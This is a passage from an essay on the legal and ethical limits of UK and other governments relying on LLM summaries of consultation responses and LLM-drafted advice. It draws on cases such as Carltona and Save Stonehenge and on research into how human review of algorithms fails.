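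In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court ruled that, if this was true, the agents hadn't received the "full hearing" that the statute promised. Chief Justice Hughes compared the duty to a judge's and wrote that "the one who decides must hear." He allowed an examiner to take the evidence and "competent subordinates" to sift and analyse it, but the person who made the findings had to consider and appraise the evidence behind them.

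The rule is narrower than the famous sentence suggests. It depended on a statute that required a hearing, and Hughes distinguished the case from "ordinary administration". Notice-and-comment rulemaking usually involves no such hearing, so *Morgan* doesn't directly stop an agency head from relying on an AI summary of the comments.

This duty is also hard to enforce. The Secretary eventually testified that he had read the agents' brief, talked to staff and dipped into a transcript of some 10,000 pages to get its drift. The US Supreme Court's second ruling in the dispute, *Morgan v. United States* (1938), voided the order, but mainly because the agents had never had a fair chance to learn the government's case and answer it. Three years later, the Court added that nobody should have questioned the Secretary about his thinking. American officials who must hold such a hearing therefore have a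 duty to consider the evidence, but rarely have to prove that they did.

### What a British minister has to know

In the main English case, *Carltona* (1943), the owners of a food factory that the government had requisitioned during the war complained that a civil servant had made the decision. Lord Greene replied that ministers have too many functions to perform them all personally, so an official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own. FTB's *Government Powers* (2020), barristers' training slides, quotes a later judge who called the official the minister's "alter ego".

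Antonia Romeo, the head of the UK civil service, restated the *Carltona* principle in a lecture at the London School of Economics on 10 November 2026, *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, to an audience that included the prime minister. Romeo (2026) said "there is no distinction between the decisions of officials and Ministers" and called this the core principle under which the civil service still operates. Its attraction is that the public always knows who answers for a decision.

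But the courts have refused to extend the principle from what officials decide to what they know. In *National Association of Health Stores and Another* (2005), retailers challenged a ban on kava-kava, a herbal product, partly because the minister hadn't known about certain research. Lord Justice Sedley, who as a barrister had proposed what became the Gunning principles, gave the leading judgment. He thought it would be an embarrassment if ministers could lawfully decide matters they knew nothing about because somebody in the department knew all about them.

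The retailers still lost, because the minister didn't legally need to know about that research. A minister must know enough to make an informed judgement, which is much less than knowing everything relevant. Sedley also said the court would have insisted on seeing the minister's briefing itself, since judges often read a document differently from the honest witness who describes it. If an LLM's summary served as the briefing, a court would presumably want to see that summary too.

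Sedley drew on an Australian case, *Peko-Wallsend* (1986), which is the closest precedent for an AI summary that omits a crucial submission. A mining company had written to earlier ministers to explain that an Aboriginal land grant would cover a valuable uranium deposit, which the official report on the claim hadn't made clear. The department had the letters but didn't mention them to the minister who approved the grant, and the High Court held that the decision couldn't stand. Ministers may rely on a summary, but a court may set aside their decision if the summary leaves out something they were bound to consider.

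In *Save Stonehenge World Heritage Site Limited* (2024), the Court of Appeal applied these cases to a road scheme that included a tunnel near Stonehenge. Campaigners argued that the transport secretary should have personally considered every response, or at least a proper summary of them. The final round alone had produced more than 1,500 new representations and documents. The judges asked where they could draw the line without requiring the minister to read everything, and got no coherent answer. They held that a minister may rely on officials' summaries unless these omit something "obviously material", meaning a point so important that ignoring it would be irrational.

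They also confirmed that if officials give a minister a document as relevant to the decision, a court will assume the minister read it unless a challenger can show otherwise. But in an earlier case, the court wouldn't assume that councillors had read material that was missing from their meeting papers and that nobody had told them to read. If officials sent a minister a link to a dashboard full of submissions, a court might or might not assume the minister had read them, depending on what officials told the minister to do with the link in the covering note.

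The judges declined to treat the Stonehenge process as equivalent to the statutory consultation in the Haringey case. The duty to consider responses conscientiously may therefore require more in a formal consultation than it did in the Stonehenge case.

### Software in the official's place

DSIT treated the lawfulness of AI-assisted reading as unresolved in its May 2025 record for Consult. General guidance doesn't settle it either. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, which *Decision making machines* (Lewin and Clapp, 2026) lists among its resources for public lawyers, calls for meaningful human control at the right stages but leaves open what counts as meaningful when 50,000 people have replied. An answer has to come from cases about human helpers and a few about simpler software.

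The Stonehenge test seems at first to allow AI-written summaries. If all that matters is whether the minister received everything obviously material, it makes no difference whether an LLM or an official wrote the summary.

But the judges assumed that somebody in the department knew what the submissions contained. A senior transport official gave evidence that staff had read the representations and considered whether they raised anything material, and the court referred to evaluation by "experienced officials". Sedley worried about one person having the knowledge while another took the decision. If an LLM reads the submissions and an official forwards its summary without opening any of them, perhaps nobody has that knowledge, and it is hard to see who would have conscientiously considered the submissions.

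*Carltona* doesn't extend to LLMs. Lord Greene treated the official's decision as the minister's because the minister answers to Parliament for the official, including for giving important work to someone too junior to do it. An LLM holds no office and can't be anyone's alter ego. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court justice to government lawyers, lists the rule against delegating discretion among the ordinary rules of public law, with *Carltona* as an exception. The most natural reading is that an LLM is a tool, like a search engine, and that an official has to adopt its results before they count as the department's.

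It can be hard to tell when a tool has become a substitute. Daly discusses a 2023 Australian case about a power to help migrants that the immigration minister had to exercise personally. Junior officials had screened out requests, so the minister never saw them. The High Court of Australia found that the officials had exceeded their authority, because deciding which cases were exceptional enough to pass on was part of the minister's own judgement. Few consultations involve such a personal power, but the case shows that filtering can amount to making a decision. Turobov and Coyle make the same point about the rules for merging themes.

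A second Australian case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), shows what can happen when nobody adopts a machine's text. A tax officer entered details into a template, and the system produced a letter that appeared to let a taxpayer settle a debt without paying further interest. The officer didn't read the letter before it was sent. The tax office later demanded the interest, and the taxpayer lost in court. Two of the three judges held that there had been no decision to waive the interest, because nobody had gone through the mental process of making one. The dissenting judge thought the legal concept of a decision had to change as governments changed how they make decisions.

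The majority's reasoning supports the case for human authorship, but the outcome is troubling because the citizen who had trusted the government's letter suffered for the government's failure to think. Simpson Grierson's *Automation under review* describes a more protective ruling about case-management software, under which a public body can't necessarily escape review by calling a step "mechanical".

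### Reasons that somebody holds

The law leaves a good deal open, so the philosophical arguments matter. Suppose a minister has to approve the plan to replace railway ticket offices with an app, and an LLM drafts the decision letter. According to the letter, the app doesn't work with screen readers, but staff will remain at the 40 largest stations, where most blind passengers travel. Neither the minister nor any official had thought about this, so although the explanation may be sensible, it isn't why the offices are closing.

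The first argument for human authorship is that the reasons a government publishes should be the ones somebody acted on. Otherwise, refuting them is pointless. If blind passengers show that they mostly use small stations, a minister who relied on the 40 stations has to think again, but one who never did can ask the LLM for another reason. In *The Sincerity of Public Reason* (2011), the legal philosopher Micah Schwartzman argues that people learn from public debate only if participants offer reasons they actually find persuasive. English law has a similar idea. Sales recalls a ruling that a home secretary who set a minimum prison term had to show "how his mind is working".

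Ministers already sign letters that other people wrote. A cabinet may also approve a policy for many different reasons, none of which appears in the announcement. On this view, the quality of the published reason is what matters, and anyone can judge that without knowing what the minister was thinking.

This reply refutes the claim that a person must compose the text, since a minister can first read a reason in a draft, find it convincing and then rely on it. It doesn't refute the claim that somebody must hold the reason, because ghostwriting normally meets that requirement. The official who drafts a letter usually knows why the minister chose the policy, or asks. A fair test of whether the minister relies on a reason is whether they would reconsider if it turned out to be false.

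### Someone who can be questioned

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain their conduct to others, who can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. An LLM can explain its earlier output, but the explanation may not match what led to that output, and an LLM can't lose its job or reputation as a consequence.

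The obvious reply is that someone else can answer for what software writes. Under *Carltona*, the minister answers for the letter whoever or whatever drafted it, just as Deloitte had to answer for its report and repay part of its fee. Software may even improve accountability, since Sales points out that developers can design automated systems to keep a good record for later review, and officials often remember decisions poorly.

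This is right about formal responsibility, but the person who answers for a decision also needs to be able to explain it. If an MP asks about screen readers and the minister can only read the letter aloud, the minister hasn't explained anything. A log of the model's outputs would help an investigator find out what happened, but the MP would still need someone to say whether the government stands by the choice.

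Parliament and the courts must also be able to find out enough about how AI is used to question it. *The Inscrutable Code* (2025) argues that both are poorly equipped to scrutinize automated government. Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026) warns that AI systems can carry out policy unseen. In the same announcement, Victoria Collins MP says individual members of the public shouldn't bear the burden of identifying and challenging harmful systems. These concerns are mostly about decisions affecting individuals, such as asylum claims, but a consultation respondent whose argument was left out of a summary also has difficulty discovering and challenging the omission.

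Blame can also land on someone who had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If a department gives an official an afternoon to approve 60 pages, and the official misses an error, the department can discipline them. The managers who chose the software and set the deadline may escape blame, although they were better placed to prevent the error.

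According to Monaghan (2026), in *Constitutional reflections on the Cabinet Secretary's Annual Lecture*, Romeo said in the lecture that the legitimacy of an impartial civil service "can come only from its effectiveness". If so, sufficiently good AI advice would need no further justification. Monaghan questions the word "only", because legality may contribute too. That seems right, since a blind passenger who loses a ticket office has little reason to accept the decision merely because the department is usually effective.

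### Understanding that comes from writing

Many officials would give a more practical reason for drafting their own advice: they don't know what they think until they try to write it down. For example, an official who has to write down what blind passengers will be able to do soon finds out whether anyone has checked this.

There is decent evidence that writing helps people learn. Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay (2020) combined 56 experiments in which school pupils wrote about science, history or mathematics, and found that writing improved their learning by about 0.3 standard deviations. The evidence on writing with an LLM is weaker. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write short essays. After the first session, 15 of the 18 who had used ChatGPT couldn't correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two of the 18 who had written unaided. The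 experiment was small, and someone writing a practice essay has less reason to remember it than an official who will have to defend a policy.

An LLM can also change what the writer believes. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. These people argued for that side more often, and their answers to a later survey moved in the same direction. Officials who let a model draft the options may therefore come to sincerely hold the views in its draft. They would then meet the demand that somebody hold the published reasons, which suggests that holding them isn't enough if the official never considered anything else.

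However, officials learn nothing from a lot of the writing they do, because they skim the evidence, copy last year's document and change the dates. An official who leaves that to an LLM and spends the week talking to passengers at ticket offices will probably understand the problem better than a colleague who wrote every word at a desk. An LLM can also prompt the official for the evidence behind each claim.

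The argument therefore supports human writing mainly where someone has to compare the options, and it depends on what officials do with the time they save. It is stronger for junior staff, who may not develop the expertise of a senior official if they never have to write a first draft. Officials who already have that expertise may lose little by delegating the draft.

### A hearing from a person

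Some people would object to a machine reading their submission even if it did so perfectly. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) offer one explanation in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, arguing that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. An official who reads a blind passenger's submission may lose their own sight one day and need help at a station, but an LLM will never be a passenger.

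In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq is sceptical of claims to such a right. Human decisions are often biased and opaque too, and Huq suggests that a right to a well-designed machine decision may serve people better.

The reply is even stronger for consultations, because many submissions would otherwise get hardly any attention. Reading 10,000 submissions at five minutes each would take one official 833 hours, or more than 22 weeks. An official with only two weeks could give each one less than half a minute. If a blind passenger sends in three pages that describe a problem with screen readers, a model that reads all three and reports the problem to an official has done more for that passenger than a person who skimmed the first paragraph.

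This shows that a machine's reading is better than none, but not that it is enough when people could also read the submissions. At the rate implied by DSIT's estimates of staff costs, 833 hours would cost about £30,000, which is a small sum for a change that affects millions of passengers but a large one for a village parking scheme. A department can also make better use of the two weeks by using a model to find the submissions that most need a person's attention.

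How much human reading people are owed depends partly on what they sent. Someone who describes how the closures would stop them getting to hospital has given testimony nobody else could, but one careful reading of a campaign letter may be enough for everyone who signed it. Even in *Morgan*, where the court treated the duty to hear as personal, it let subordinates sift the evidence.

### Why human review often fails

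Governments usually respond to these concerns by promising that a person will check the AI's work. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some emphasized that officials could override the algorithm, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argued that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. They struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and often override it in the wrong cases.

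Green's second objection was that policies requiring human oversight can make things worse. The promise of a human check makes it easier to introduce a faulty system, and shifts responsibility from the agency and the developer to the person doing the checking. Green wanted agencies to show that an algorithm suits the job and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works. He also wanted the public to be able to review that justification before the agency uses the system.

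Later research partly supports him. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating things. This is awkward for a department that has a model draft the advice and a person decide whether it is sound, because checking the draft is a decision, the kind of task where the combinations did worse.

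Deference to machines is at most part of the explanation, though. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually alert, because they took part soon after a scandal in which the tax authority had used an algorithm and wrongly accused parents of benefit fraud. In Scotland, reviewers changed Consult's labels on about 40% of answers, so they weren't simply approving everything.

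That may not last as the tools improve. A reviewer who finds a mistake every minute has a reason to keep looking. If a model makes one serious mistake in 500 answers and each check takes 20 seconds, the reviewer will come across one about every two and three-quarter hours. People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images of everyday objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

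These experiments predate current models, and most involved predictions or visual searches rather than consultation summaries. But the last finding suggests that a better model could make fewer errors while the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. That may still be an improvement. If a tool's mistakes fall from 200 to 20 and the reviewer's miss rate rises from 7% to 30%, the errors that get through fall from 14 to six. But the department shouldn't tell the public that human review is what keeps the system safe.

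Green's demand for evidence beforehand is the most useful and least expensive part of his argument. A department could remove ten known arguments from a test summary and count how many of the omissions its reviewers notice. Public review of every tool would be harder to justify, since a model that corrects spelling doesn't need it.

### When a signature means something

Signing takes almost no effort, but the presumption in the Stonehenge case gives a signature considerable legal weight. Romeo observed that almost every problem the state faces involves setting incentives. An official with 60 fluent pages to clear by Friday has a strong incentive to sign. A department that wants the signature to be more than a formality has to make refusing possible, and sometimes easy.

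The simplest safeguard is to have the person responsible write down the choice and the main reasons before anyone asks an LLM for a draft. Half a page is enough. For the ticket offices, it might read: "Close them. The saving matters more to me than the loss of face-to-face help, provided blind passengers have another way to buy a ticket." The LLM can then improve the wording and add the evidence, but the minister has already made the judgement. If the draft shows that blind passengers have no other way to buy a ticket, the minister knows the decision has to change.

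Other signs are easy to check afterwards:

| What to look at | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Time between receiving the draft and signing it | Ten minutes for 60 pages |
| The signer's answers to a colleague's questions, without the text | They can't name the best objection or who loses most |
| Drafts the signer has sent back | None out of 200 |
| Errors planted in a test copy | The signer finds three out of ten |
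| The signer's note of what they read | "All relevant material" |

None of these tests is conclusive. Somebody who has worked on railways for 20 years may need little time to review a draft, and a signer may send no drafts back because colleagues have already corrected them. But an official who fails several of the tests probably hasn't adopted the text in any useful sense.

The last row matters most to respondents. An honest note might record that the minister read a four-page summary and the 20 submissions about screen readers, and that an official read the other 980. This would be less impressive than claiming to have considered everything, but passengers could judge whether it was enough. A court could also rely on the note instead of presuming that the minister had considered the responses.

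Turobov and Coyle propose a second signature for the method. The manager who approves the model's instructions, the software and the deadline should provide it. The official who signs the advice would still be responsible for the judgement, but wouldn't take the blame for conditions they didn't set.

The UK government will soon have a chance to write such rules. Monaghan reports that Romeo promised "ethical and transparent deployment of AI with appropriate guardrails". He also reports that a refreshed Civil Service Code is due in spring 2027 and that a review of the civil service should reach the prime minister before the summer. The Code already requires honesty and objectivity. It could also require officials who put their name to advice to be able to explain it without using the software that wrote it.
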